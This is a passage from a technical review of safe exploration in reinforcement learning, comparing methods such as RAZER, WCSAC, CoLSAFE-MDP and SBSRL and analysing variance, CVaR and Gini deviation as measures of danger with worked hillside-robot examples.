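| 0.005 | 0.001 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

OVD-Explorer matched or beat DOAC in every room, but many of the gaps were only a single run. The clearest difference was in the noisiest room, where, in one recorded trial, DOAC and DSAC got stuck in the noisy left half while OVD-Explorer searched the right. When the goal was in the noisier half, a version without the pessimistic shift in the mean did better in two of the four rooms, about the same in one and worse in one.

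Avoiding noise probably doesn't explain how OVD-Explorer first found the goal, which took it 229 rounds of training in the noisiest room, compared with 1,222 for DOAC. Until a learner reaches the goal, every return is zero, so its critics' estimates have almost no spread from which to detect noisy movement. Liu and colleagues report that, in one trial, the noise estimates stayed very low and inaccurate for about the first thousand rounds, and that uncertainty from lack of experience guided the search until then.

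They also tested the method on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with ten runs per task. In five tasks with random disturbances, the better version of OVD-Explorer averaged 423, compared with 408 for DSAC and 270 for DOAC, though DOAC did best on the noisy one-legged hopper. In five standard tasks without added disturbances, the averages were 7,154, 6,229 and 5,549, respectively. The lead over DSAC was about 4% in the noisy tasks and 15% in the standard ones. If avoiding environmental noise were the main source of the gain, one would expect a larger lead in the noisy tasks. However, these averages mix tasks with very different scales. On the noisy four-legged robot, the lead over DSAC was statistically significant for episodes of up to 500 steps but not for longer ones.

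The paper argues that a purely risk-averse learner explores too little, but its experiments don't test this. It classifies DSAC as neither optimistic nor risk-averse, so the results show that OVD-Explorer often outperforms optimistic methods that ignore noise, but not that it outperforms risk-averse ones. The paper also reports returns but not crashes or falls during training.

### A planner with a separate safety limit

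Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, avoid noise for both reasons. Their planner, RAZER, which they first presented in 2021, learns a model of how the world moves and uses it to imagine the results of many possible sequences of actions. It concentrates on the best sequences, takes the first step and plans again. The model is an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts a bell curve for the next state. For each imagined sequence, the planner adds up

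cost = task cost + a × noise − b × ignorance + safety penalty

where noise comes from the width of the bell curves, ignorance comes from the disagreement between networks, and a and b are weights. The safety penalty is large, and it applies whenever the predicted probability of entering a forbidden region exceeds a set tolerance. This probability includes both kinds of uncertainty. Ignorance therefore attracts the planner in general but can rule out a sequence that might end somewhere forbidden.

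RAZER measures noise in the next state rather than in the return, so it can learn that a bridge is windy by being blown about on it, without falling off. But it also counts harmless buffeting as noise, as Law's entropy measure did.

Vlastelica and colleagues tested this in a maze with three bridges over lava. The top bridge has walls but is the longest route. The bottom one is shorter and has no walls, and the middle one is the shortest but has strong random crosswinds. They compared RAZER with PETS, an earlier planner that considers only the average cost. PETS found a route over the bottom bridge and stopped exploring. With the ignorance bonus, RAZER explored much more of the maze. A bonus that also rewarded noise could have kept RAZER at the windy bridge, because more data would never have made the wind predictable.

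They then gave both planners the same model, trained on data from a run with the ignorance bonus. PETS still sometimes tried the windy bridge and reached the goal in 58% of 50 runs. The noise penalty raised RAZER's success rate to as much as 96%, although a very large penalty made it move very slowly. This is good evidence that penalising noise makes a trained planner safer. But the figures don't include falls while RAZER was gathering the data, so we can't conclude much from them about safety during exploration. Vlastelica and colleagues warn that a model with too little data can underestimate the uncertainty in an unsafe region, which can lead the planner to enter it.

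A test with a running robot comes closer to measuring failures during training. The robot learned its model from scratch, with noise disturbing its movements at high speed, and had to keep its body below an imaginary ceiling. RAZER broke this limit far less often than PETS, which had the same penalty for predicted violations but didn't compute their probability. Separately, the noise penalty helped the robot reach higher returns sooner. In another test, a robot arm planned with an accurate simulator instead of learning a model. It slid a box along the table through the zone where its grip was unreliable and lifted it only afterwards. It dropped the box in fewer than 20% of attempts, even under considerable noise.

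Other researchers would penalise a learner's ignorance rather than reward it. *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning* (2021) uses PETS's method of predicting the future but penalises uncertainty, treating ignorance as the greater concern for safe behaviour. *SHAPO* (2026) makes a learner's updates pessimistic about what it does not know. The disagreement is about what an unfamiliar place might contain. If the designer can mark out everything dangerous in advance, as with the lava, RAZER can safely explore the rest. If not, its bonus will attract it to dangers that nobody listed.

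### Optimism in pursuit of a cautious policy

A learner can also be optimistic while exploring and cautious in its final policy. In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) seek a final policy with the best possible CVaR, computed over the worst 25% of outcomes. To find it quickly, their learner explores as if each action's CVaR were as high as the data allow. RACER, the rally-car method, has a similar goal but treats uncertainty pessimistically, lowering the score when its critics disagree.

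The learner keeps a distribution of returns for each action and moves some probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible one. The amount it moves is

shift = c / √n

where n is the number of times it has tried the action and c is a constant. This comes from a standard result in statistics about how far an observed distribution is likely to be from the true one. Keramati and colleagues prove that, with a large enough c, the method is very likely to overestimate the CVaR of a fixed policy, whatever fraction of outcomes the designer chooses. They have no such proof for a policy that changes as the learner improves.

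Suppose the hillside robot judges each route by its worst 10% of outcomes, with c at 0.5 and 10 as the best possible return. After 100 trips by the short route and five falls, the shift is 0.05, which is just enough to remove the falls from the estimate, so the route's optimistic CVaR is 10 although its true CVaR is -20. After 10,000 trips, the shift would be 0.005 and the optimistic CVaR would be -17. The long route's CVaR stays at 6, so if falls happen at their average rate, the robot takes the short route about 130 times and falls six or seven times before it learns the cautious policy of taking the long route.

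In tests, the optimistic method found good CVaR policies faster than learners with ε-greedy exploration. In one task, the learner could replace a machine at any of 25 stages. At the last stage, the average cost was about 8 for keeping the machine, with wide variation, and about 10 for replacing it, with little variation. The best policy for the worst quarter of outcomes replaces the machine at that stage, and the optimistic method found this policy quickly. It also did better in a simulation of HIV treatment, where the learner chose drugs every 20 days.

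The most relevant results for safety come from a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the learner chose insulin doses after meals. Keramati and colleagues tuned the settings on one simulated patient and tested them on three others. The table shows the percentage of training episodes in which blood sugar became dangerously high or low, averaged over ten runs:

| Patient | ε-greedy | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
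| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

Optimism roughly halved these failures, even though the method does nothing to avoid them while the learner still knows little. Keramati and colleagues call this a side benefit of reaching a safe policy sooner. The ε-greedy learner's random doses may also explain some of the difference. Efficient learning can make training safer when the learner survives its failures and would otherwise keep repeating them, but it can't help with a failure that ends training. Keramati and colleagues recommend the method where bad outcomes are "undesirable but not catastrophic" and treat safe exploration as a separate problem. The later Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic also pairs optimistic exploration with a risk-averse goal.

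### An objection to adding the two uncertainties

Some methods estimate ignorance and noise separately and combine them in a weighted sum. *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration* (Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis, 2023) argues that this leads to excessive risk-taking, because ignorance shrinks during training and noise does not. A bonus equal to the sum therefore never fades completely, and what remains rewards the agent for seeking noise, as in Mavrin and colleagues' ten-armed bandit.

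The objection is sound for bonuses of this kind, but it applies less to RAZER, which also adds the two terms, but as a bonus for ignorance and a penalty for noise. The bonus shrinks as the agent learns while the penalty remains, so late in training RAZER is more likely to err by being too cautious. Early in training, a large ignorance bonus can still outweigh the noise penalty and lead the agent into danger.

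Malekzadeh and colleagues propose estimating the two together. Their learner keeps a belief about the parameters of the return distribution, combines the distributions that it considers plausible and takes the action with the highest

score = mean − variance of the combined distribution

If the combination is an ordinary average over the learner's beliefs, the method still adds ignorance to noise. In the earlier example of five critics, four predicted a certain return of 10 for the short route and one predicted a 25% chance of a fall. The pooled variance is 171, the sum of the critics' average noise (135) and the variance of their means (36). If all five critics predict a 5% chance of a fall, the noise alone is 171. Both cases score 7 − 171 = −164. Ignorance now lowers the score, so the method is closer to RACER than to the optimistic methods above, and nothing in its formula draws the learner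 towards the unknown.

Malekzadeh and colleagues tested the new method on two Atari games with rare rewards and on a highway driving simulator that penalised unsafe driving. They compared it with a method guided by ignorance alone, a method that adds the two uncertainties, and Mavrin and colleagues' method, which uses a fading bonus for spread. Over ten runs per task, the new method earned more reward than all three, and its results varied less. The method guided by ignorance alone did especially badly on the highway, which supports taking noise into account where bad luck has serious consequences. But the methods also differ in how they represent returns, so the comparison can't show that adding the uncertainties caused the lower scores. The paper also reports only reward, not the number of collisions.

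They also criticise information-directed methods as too slow for large problems because such methods have to learn how the environment responds to actions. This criticism doesn't apply to Nikolov and colleagues' version, which estimates returns directly without learning a model of the environment.

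## The case for specifying danger directly

Most of the methods described so far infer danger from reward, or from how unpredictable an action's results are. RAZER was an exception, because its designers marked out the lava in advance and gave it a separate penalty. Some researchers propose always separating the two. The designer defines harm independently of reward, and the learner may try any action it is confident won't cause too much harm. Such a learner can cross an area where only the rewards are erratic, and it avoids a wall that does the same damage every time.

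The strongest argument for specifying danger directly is that it can guarantee safety during learning. Under stated assumptions, researchers can prove that a learner has at least a 95% chance of never entering an unsafe state. A variance penalty gives no such guarantee, because a few lucky outcomes can hide the variance. But the designer has to supply what the proofs depend on, usually a harm signal, some behaviour that is safe from the start, and a limit on how abruptly conditions can change. In some methods, a helper who can intervene replaces some of these requirements.

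### Limits on average cost

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward. The learner maximises its average return while keeping its average total cost below a limit. A common approach turns the limit into an adjustable penalty:

objective = average return − λ × (average cost − limit)

The algorithm raises λ while the agent exceeds the safety limit and lowers it while the agent stays below the limit. Suppose λ is the penalty for each fall on the hillside and the limit is 0.02 falls per trip. The short route's average return is 1 higher than the long route's, but it causes 0.05 more falls per trip, so the two routes tie when λ is 20. If λ starts below 20, it rises only while the robot is falling too often, so the learner finds the right penalty by breaking the limit.

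A constraint of this kind applies to the final policy, but damage during training adds up over every policy the learner tries. *SHAPO* aims to reduce this total. Before each update, the algorithm finds a nearby version of the policy that performs worse, works out how to improve it, and applies the same change to the original. In a simple example with a Gaussian policy, this strengthens the response to rare bad actions. For an action three standard deviations from the policy's mean, and a shift of 0.1, the update is about 30% larger than normal if the action was bad and 24% smaller if it was good. In two navigation tasks and two walking tasks, with five runs each, adding this step to existing constrained algorithms improved safety, performance or both. Very unsafe episodes also became rarer. The method still doesn't guarantee that any particular policy stays within the limit.

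Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object to limits on average cost for another reason. A car must keep a safe distance at every moment, and an average over the whole journey gives little weight to a single dangerous step. They instead maximise the long-run chance of staying within a set of safe states, and rewrite this objective as a form of exponential utility. Each step's score is the logarithm of the probability that the next state is safe. Taking the exponential of the summed scores multiplies these probabilities, which gives the chance of staying safe for the whole journey. If each step has a 99% chance of being safe, the chance of staying safe for 100 steps is only 37%.

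In Lin and colleagues' method, an emergency controller is designed to protect the system even if a second controller, which optimizes performance, makes the worst possible choice. They prove that the learning converges, but this doesn't protect the system before it converges.

### Limits on the worst costs

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, illustrate the problem with averages with a two-step episode. At each step, the learner can make a move that brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. If the limit on average total cost is 1.95, the learner can make the move at each step with probability 0.9, for an average total cost of 1.8. But 81% of episodes will then have a total cost of 2, over the limit.

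Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, limits the CVaR of the cost, which here means the average over the most costly fraction of outcomes. A cost critic predicts the mean and variance of the total cost, and the algorithm treats the distribution as a bell curve. For the worst 10%, this gives

CVaR of cost = mean cost + 1.755 × standard deviation of cost

With a CVaR limit of 15, an action with a mean harm of 10 passes if the standard deviation is 2 (CVaR of about 13.5) but fails if it is 4 (CVaR of about 17). Noise therefore counts against an action again, but only noise in the harm signal, not in the reward.

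Yang and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal near a hazardous area, where each step inside the area cost 1. They trained each method three times, with a limit of 15, and ran 300 test episodes:

| Method | Average cost | Average cost of worst 10% | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC without a limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC with a limit on average cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
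| Limit on worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| Limit on worst 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| Limit on worst 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | -0.43 |

The learner with a limit on average cost stayed within it, but about 99% of its total cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. Its worst episodes were more than twice as costly as those of the learner with no limit. Limiting cost in the worst 10% of episodes solved this problem but gave the lowest return in the table.

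These costs are far from normally distributed, so the formula is unreliable. If one episode in ten has a cost of 100 and the rest have none, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. The formula then gives a CVaR of about 63, but the true figure is 100, so a policy can pass the test and still exceed the limit.

The algorithm also measures noise but not uncertainty due to limited data, so a critic that has seen no hazards may predict a low cost with high confidence. The cautious versions had fewer violations during training, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with no knowledge of its environment cannot strictly satisfy a safety constraint while exploring.

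### Exploring from a certified set

A learner that has to stay safe from the first step must start with some knowledge of what is safe. SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause published in 2015, begins with a set of options the designer knows are safe. It estimates the safety of the other options, with a margin of error, and tries only those that are safe even on a pessimistic estimate. Each test narrows the margins and may bring more options into the set.

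SafeOpt is a bandit method, so it can try any certified option at any time, but a robot has to travel to a place before testing it. In 2016, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause therefore extended the approach to Markov decision processes by requiring a safe path to each new state and a safe path back. These methods use Gaussian processes, statistical models that give an estimate and a margin of error at every point. Their computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, a serious drawback for a robot such as a Mars rover.

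*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes the same short time to update however much data the learner has. Its algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, assumes that the learner knows where each action leads but not how safe or rewarding each place is. It also assumes a known limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast safety can change with distance.

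Suppose slopes above 30° are unsafe, and the slope changes by at most 2° per metre. The robot measures a slope of 20° where it stands, accurate to within 1°. The true slope there is at most 21°, so everywhere within 4.5 metres must be safe. The robot can certify those places without visiting them, provided it can reach them and return without leaving safe ground.

CoLSAFE-MDP keeps a pessimistic set of states that it has certified in this way, and an optimistic set of states that might still prove safe. The robot moves only within the pessimistic set. It considers the certified states that are next to an uncertified state in the optimistic set, goes to the one with the widest margin of error, and takes measurements on the way. Once the margins throughout the certified set are narrow enough, the robot stops expanding the set and starts to seek reward inside it, using optimistic estimates of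 reward but still pessimistic estimates of harm.

Murali and colleagues prove that the learner has at least a chosen probability of never entering an unsafe state. The designer can set this probability anywhere below 100%, and their experiments use 95%. The proof builds the set of safe states one state at a time. If all the margins of error are correct, the states already in the set are safe, and any new state is close enough to one of them that its safety can't have dropped below the threshold. Noisy measurements slow this process, but they don't make a state count as dangerous, because the robot can take more measurements. The theorem assumes that each state has a fixed level of safety and that every action has a predictable result, so it wouldn't cover a robot that a gust might blow off course.

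Averaging over neighbouring states also leaves an error that more data cannot remove. In the experiments, the Lipschitz constant was 0.08 and the average covered cells up to one unit away, so the margin never dropped below 0.08. Certifying an unvisited neighbour subtracts another 0.08. An estimate therefore has to exceed the safety threshold by at least 0.16 to extend the set to the next cell. The guarantee on reward is loose for the same reason. With a discount factor of 0.99, it allows a shortfall of more than 16, where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100.

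Murali and colleagues compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. In a random 20 by 20 grid, both methods avoided every unsafe state and found similar rewards. CoLSAFE-MDP needed more steps but much less computing time. On a 40 by 40 map of Martian terrain, where slopes above 29° made one sixth of the cells unsafe, CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and had one.

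They also report that CoLSAFE-MDP certified 1,979 safe states on this map, nearly three times as many as SNO-MDP's 674. But a 40 by 40 map has only 1,600 cells, of which about 1,330 were safe, so 1,979 cannot be a count of different safe cells. They reused the Lipschitz constant from the random grid without reporting whether the Martian slopes satisfied it, and the safety guarantee depends on that constant. If the ground drops faster than the constant allows, the robot may certify a cell beyond the edge of a cliff.

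### One limit for every plausible model

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the effects of the learner's actions are known. Their algorithm, SBSRL, samples many models of how the environment might work and accepts a policy only if its predicted average cost is within the limit in every model.

SBSRL applies the safety limit to each model's prediction, whereas RACER pools the predictions. In the earlier example, one prediction in five gives the short route a 25% chance of a fall and the rest give it none. If the limit is a 10% chance of a fall, the pooled risk of 5% is acceptable, but SBSRL rejects the route because one model's predicted risk exceeds the limit. It would accept the route if all five models predicted a 5% risk. SBSRL therefore restricts exploration more when the models disagree about harm than when they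 agree on a moderate risk.

The safety proof requires at least one sample model to be close to the truth. A policy that is safe in that model is nearly safe in reality, and a slightly stricter limit covers the difference. The reduction in the limit is

closeness × √(number of state dimensions) × (episode length)² × largest cost per step / noise

where closeness is the largest error allowed in the best sample, and noise is the standard deviation of the random disturbance at each step. For the same modelling error, a noisier system needs a smaller reduction, because random disturbances blur the difference between two similar models. A variance penalty would instead treat the noisier system as more dangerous. (Noise can still raise the average cost itself, which the limit covers.)

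If each sample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being close enough, the learner needs about 30,000 samples to be 95% sure that at least one is. Each sample's chance shrinks exponentially as the state gains dimensions. Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their experiments with Gaussian processes, which would give 95% confidence only if each sample had about a 9.5% chance of being close enough.

SBSRL maximises predicted reward without an exploration bonus, but its policy must pass through a minimum total amount of uncertainty. If the most rewarding safe policy is already informative enough, this requirement has no effect. If no safe policy can meet it, the learner stops exploring and keeps the best safe policy it can find. Vignola and colleagues prove that this policy is close to the best one the learner can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. The proof doesn't cover better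 policies that may exist beyond a stretch of unsafe ones.

The guarantee also applies to the average cost of each episode's policy, so a single episode can still exceed the limit by chance. It assumes a known bound on the error in the initial model and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound.

In simulation, the learner had to swing up a pendulum with a limit on its speed, and a pole on a cart with a limit on the cart's position. In five runs of each task, SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout training and came close to the best possible return. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks. These runs used a faster sampling method that the theorem doesn't cover, but a version closer to the theory also had no violations in a separate comparison.

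Vignola and colleagues then trained a small remote-controlled race car to drive around a tyre barrier to a goal. They measured harm as the kinetic energy lost in collisions and set a limit that allowed minor contact. They first gathered 25,000 steps of real driving with a safe but mediocre policy and used the data to train five neural networks. Over 75 further episodes, repeated three times, the car earned more reward than the original policy and stayed within the limit. A version that used only the average harm prediction did more harm in collisions.

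SBSRL also stayed within the limits in five simulated tasks, including driving a race car and controlling a humanoid robot, with 25 runs each, and it earned more reward than the other safe methods. But Vignola and colleagues state that the guarantees don't cover the neural-network version, because nothing ensures that one of its five trained networks is close to the truth. The race-car result is still evidence that checking every model is useful in practice.

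### Bounding the risk of each action

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) requires neither smoothness nor a policy that is safe from the start. Its learner observes which nearby states are unsafe but has to learn how reliably its actions work. It updates its beliefs by counting the results of each action, then uses those beliefs to estimate the risk of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps, assuming that it acts as safely as possible after the first step.

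The learner calculates both the mean of this risk and its standard deviation, which here measures ignorance. It combines them using Cantelli's inequality, a general result about how far a quantity is likely to exceed its mean:

bound = mean risk + standard deviation × √(C / (1 − C))

where C is the required confidence. Suppose the mean risk is 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.03 and C is 90%. The square root of 0.9/0.1 is 3, so the bound is 0.02 + 3 × 0.03 = 0.11. The learner can be at least 90% confident that the true risk is no more than 11%. If the designer allows a risk of 5%, the learner must avoid this action for now. Once further experience has reduced the standard deviation to 0.01, the bound drops to 0.05 and the action becomes available.

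Cantelli's inequality holds for a distribution of any shape, so its bound is cautious. If the learner's belief followed a bell curve, the 90% bound in the example would be about 0.06. At 99% confidence, Cantelli's bound is 0.32, and the bell curve's is 0.09. Mitta and colleagues also approximate the mean and the standard deviation, so the bound is approximate. As the learner revisits a state, the confidence it requires falls towards zero, until only the mean risk counts. If every action exceeds the limit, the learner takes the one with the lowest mean risk.

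They tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with a narrow bridge, where 4% of moves went in the wrong direction. The learner could see two steps ahead. The table gives averages over ten runs:

| Learner | Risk limit | Safe crossings | Entries into unsafe states | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a penalty | None | 415 | 991 | 1,500 |
| No prior knowledge | 33% | 404 | 54 | 500 |
| Roughly correct prior | 1% | 385 | 0.5 | 500 |
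| Accurate prior | 1% | 407 | 14 | 500 |
| Accurate prior | 0.33% | 421 | 1.1 | 500 |

Every cautious learner in the table did far better than Q-learning, although a learner with no prior knowledge and a 1% limit could get stuck. At the 1% limit, the accurate prior led to more failures than the rough one. The accurate prior put the chance of slipping towards an adjacent hazard at only 1%, so the learner would walk beside hazards, taking more of the risk that the designer allowed. With the rough prior, the learner's initial estimate was about 6%, so it kept its distance.

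The limit also applies to each step, not to the whole crossing. The shortest crossing takes 22 steps, and a robot that took a 1% risk at each step would fail on about 20% of crossings. A designer who wants to limit failures per crossing has to set a much lower limit per step.

### Handing over control

A learner can also hand control to a more reliable policy when its confidence is low. In *Learning to Explore when Mistakes are Not Allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) first train a safety policy to return the system to a stable condition, such as a balanced pole. They then freeze it and train a second policy to reach various goals. At each step, a distributional critic estimates how well the safety policy could recover, and the system averages the lowest 10% of the critic's predicted values. If this average is too low, the safety policy acts; otherwise, the goal-seeking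 policy does.

The safety policy can work far from where it trained if the danger is the same there. A pole on a cart, for example, balances the same way wherever the cart is. In the cart task, the learner made at most 27 mistakes per run while exploring and reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an ordinary learner that made far more mistakes. In a simulated drone task, it made at most seven mistakes and reached nearly as many goals as the ordinary learner, although its results varied more. Some runs had no mistakes. These figures don't include mistakes made while training the safety policy.

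The number of mistakes depended strongly on which safety policy the learner used. In one failed episode, the critics' estimates differed widely before the mistake, which suggests that the safety policy had trained too little in that situation. The switching rule doesn't account for this disagreement, so it can rely on a safety policy that hasn't learned to recover. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest including it in the rule, and they offer no theoretical guarantees.

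A human expert can replace the safety policy. Cohen and colleagues proposed leaving exploration to a mentor, and later theoretical work covers how often a learner has to ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) treats each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake in that round. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs, so a single payoff of zero reduces it to zero.

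They prove that, in general, a learner must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn in a setting where mistakes are recoverable, and the learner can apply what it learns to similar situations, it can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's. The same group later extended this to Markov decision processes with irreversible actions.

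This approach learns what is safe from the mentor's choices, so it doesn't need a numerical harm signal or a certified starting set. But someone competent must be available to answer before the learner acts, and the learner can only be expected to be as safe as that person. The approach also needs a reliable way to measure how similar two situations are. If a dangerous situation looks like one the mentor has already handled, the learner may act without asking.

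## Does high variance indicate danger?

When nobody can mark out the hazards in advance or answer a robot's requests for help, the robot has to infer danger from the rewards it collects. Many researchers use the variance of the returns as a sign of danger. Jain and colleagues observed in 2018 that most methods for handling risk in Markov decision processes try to reduce this variance. The idea comes from finance, where Harry Markowitz used variance in 1952 to control the risk of a portfolio. If returns follow a bell curve, the mean and variance determine the whole distribution, so of two options with the same mean, the one with the higher variance has worse bad outcomes.

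### How rare failures raise the variance

The returns of a robot that can crash are unlikely to follow a bell curve. They tend to form a tall peak for ordinary runs and a small second peak, much lower down, for crashes. If all ordinary runs have the same return, then

variance = p × (1 − p) × L²

where p is the probability of a failure and L is the return it costs. On the short hillside route, this is 0.05 × 0.95 × 60², or 171. If a fall cost 120 instead of 60, the mean would drop by only 3, from 7 to 4, but the variance would rise fourfold to 684.

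Variance can therefore reveal failures that barely affect the mean. A fall on one trip in a thousand would lower the mean by 0.06 but add about 3.6 to the variance. That increase would stand out if the returns from ordinary trips had a variance of 0.25.

### High variance without danger, and danger without variance

Unexpectedly good outcomes also raise variance. Suppose an option pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 9, so under a variance penalty with k = 1, it scores 1 − 9 = −8. An option that always pays zero scores 0, so the learner chooses it, although the other option can never do worse. This violates monotonicity, the rule that an option that does at least as well as another in every case must not count as riskier. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists monotonicity among the standard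 requirements for a coherent measure of risk. A learner that violates it may avoid a place after finding an occasional large reward there.

A disaster that is certain to happen, however, has no variance. In the formula above, a 95% chance of a fall gives the same variance as a 5% chance, and a 100% chance gives zero. Only the low mean counts against a certain fall, and a heavy variance penalty on the alternatives can outweigh it. A route where the robot always falls scores −50 whatever k is, while the short route scores 7 − 171k. If these are the only two routes, the robot chooses the certain fall when k exceeds 1/3.

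A sensible k for this problem is much smaller, about 0.006, but the right value depends on the unit of reward. If the designer chooses k with returns in dollars and later records them in cents, the means grow by a factor of 100 and the variances by a factor of 10,000. This has the same effect as raising k to 0.6, so the robot would choose falling on every trip over falling on one trip in twenty.

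Some harms don't affect the reward. Suppose the long route crosses a field of seedlings, and the robot crushes a few on every trip. If its owner rewards it only for delivering parcels, the return is still 6, and no calculation based on returns can reveal the damage. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that misspecified rewards are a problem for designers, but their controllability measure uses the same rewards, so it doesn't reflect such harms either.

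Someone has to supply the missing information, for example through a cost constraint. Zhang and colleagues suggest another way, which penalises a policy according to the share of time it spends in a set of safe states:

penalty = −log(share of time in safe states − required share)

If a policy must spend at least 95% of its time in safe states, the penalty is about 3.2 when it spends 99% there and 4.6 when it spends 96%. The penalty grows without limit as the share approaches 95%. It would protect the seedlings if the designer knew to leave their field out of the safe set.

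### Counting only the downside

One way to avoid penalizing good surprises is to use semi-variance, which averages the squared distances of outcomes below the mean and counts everything above the mean as zero. The 10% chance of 10 has a semi-variance of 0.9, so with a penalty of 1 it scores 0.1 and beats the sure zero. The short route still has a semi-variance of 162, almost as high as its variance. However, semi-variance also grows with the square of the stakes. If the prize is 100 instead of 10, the mean is 10 and the semi-variance is 90, so the option scores -80 and loses to the sure zero again.

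CVaR avoids this fault at any scale. The worst 10% of outcomes for the option with the prize are all zero, so it ties with the sure zero, and it would not rank lower at any other fraction. CVaR also gives a certain fall a score of -50.

Some researchers instead subtract from the mean a multiple of the CVaR deviation, which is the mean minus the CVaR. With a multiple between 0 and 1, the result is a weighted average of the mean and the CVaR. With a multiple above 1, the mean gets a negative weight and the original fault returns. For example, a multiple of 2 gives the option with the prize a score of 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. A measure of spread alone cannot detect a certain disaster, because it is by definition zero for any outcome that never varies. None of these measures, including CVaR, can detect the crushed seedlings.

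### Gini deviation

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, proposed replacing variance with Gini deviation, which is half the average gap between the returns of two independent runs:

Gini deviation = ½ × average of |first return − second return|

Variance is half the average squared gap. Leaving out the square means that Gini deviation grows in proportion to the returns, so a switch from dollars to cents changes no decisions. (Both papers by Luo and colleagues state that variance is at least √3 times the Gini deviation, but that inequality holds for the standard deviation.)

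Their other reason is that a variance penalty can make learning erratic. Policy gradient methods run the current policy several times, then adjust its parameters in the direction that seems to improve the score. With a variance penalty, this calculation includes squared returns, so a few runs with large returns can dominate an update.

With a penalty of 1, the mean minus the Gini deviation is the average return of the worse of two runs. The short route scores 7 − 2.85 = 4.15 and loses to the long route. The 10% chance of 10 scores 0.1 and beats the sure zero, and a larger prize would not change that ranking. But Gini deviation also counts unusually high returns as spread, so a penalty above about 1.11 would put the sure zero ahead.

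Luo and colleagues tested the method in a maze where each move gave a reward of -1. One cell on the shorter path gave a random reward of -15, -1 or 13, which also averaged -1. When they raised the goal reward from 20 to 40, three methods that penalise the variance of the return became worse at finding the noise-free path, although the change added no noise to that path.

In a simulated spacecraft landing, the right side of the ground gave a random bonus that averaged zero and had a standard deviation of 90. The variance-based methods failed to learn reasonable policies. The Gini learner earned about as much as a learner with no risk penalty and landed on the left more often. But it needed 30 complete runs for each batch of data, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it uses data less efficiently than methods that update after every run or step. This inefficiency would be a serious drawback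 on a real machine.

In 2025, Luo and colleagues compared nine measures of spread. The first two columns of figures below apply each measure to a 5% chance of losing 60, as on the short route, and to a 5% chance of gaining 60. The last column gives test results, including how often the spacecraft landed on the side without noise:

| Measure | Rare loss | Rare gain | Result in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
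| Variance | 171 | 171 | Unstable learning in the maze |
| Standard deviation | 13.1 | 13.1 | Under 60% |
| Gini deviation | 2.85 | 2.85 | Over 80% |
| Average distance from the mean | 5.7 | 5.7 | Over 80% |
| Average distance from the median | 3 | 3 | Under 60% |
| Range from 10% to 90% quantile | 0 | 0 | Lower than the best four |
| Semi-variance | 162 | 8.6 | Unstable learning in the maze |
| Square root of semi-variance | 12.7 | 2.9 | Over 80% |
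| CVaR deviation (worst 10%) | 27 | 3 | Over 80% |

Gini deviation makes learning more stable but doesn't distinguish a rare loss from a rare gain. CVaR deviation and the square root of semi-variance make learning more stable and do distinguish the two. They also worked with the widest range of penalty weights in the maze. The range between quantiles is a poor choice for safety because it is unaffected by any failure rarer than its lower cut-off. In both papers, however, most of the noise the learner had to avoid was as harmless as Gehring and Precup's slippery patches, so the results show which measures help a learner avoid noise but not which ones prevent accidents.

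### Noise in one step and over a whole run

The variance of a single reward can also differ greatly from the variance of the return. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) give an example in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*. An agent's first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and it can choose either 0 or 1 as its second. If it always chooses the opposite of its first reward, both rewards vary but their total is always 1.

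Small amounts of noise can also add up. Suppose each of 100 steps randomly adds or subtracts 1. If the steps are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 10. If a hidden fault makes all the steps in a run go the same way, the standard deviation is 100, although each step has the same variance.

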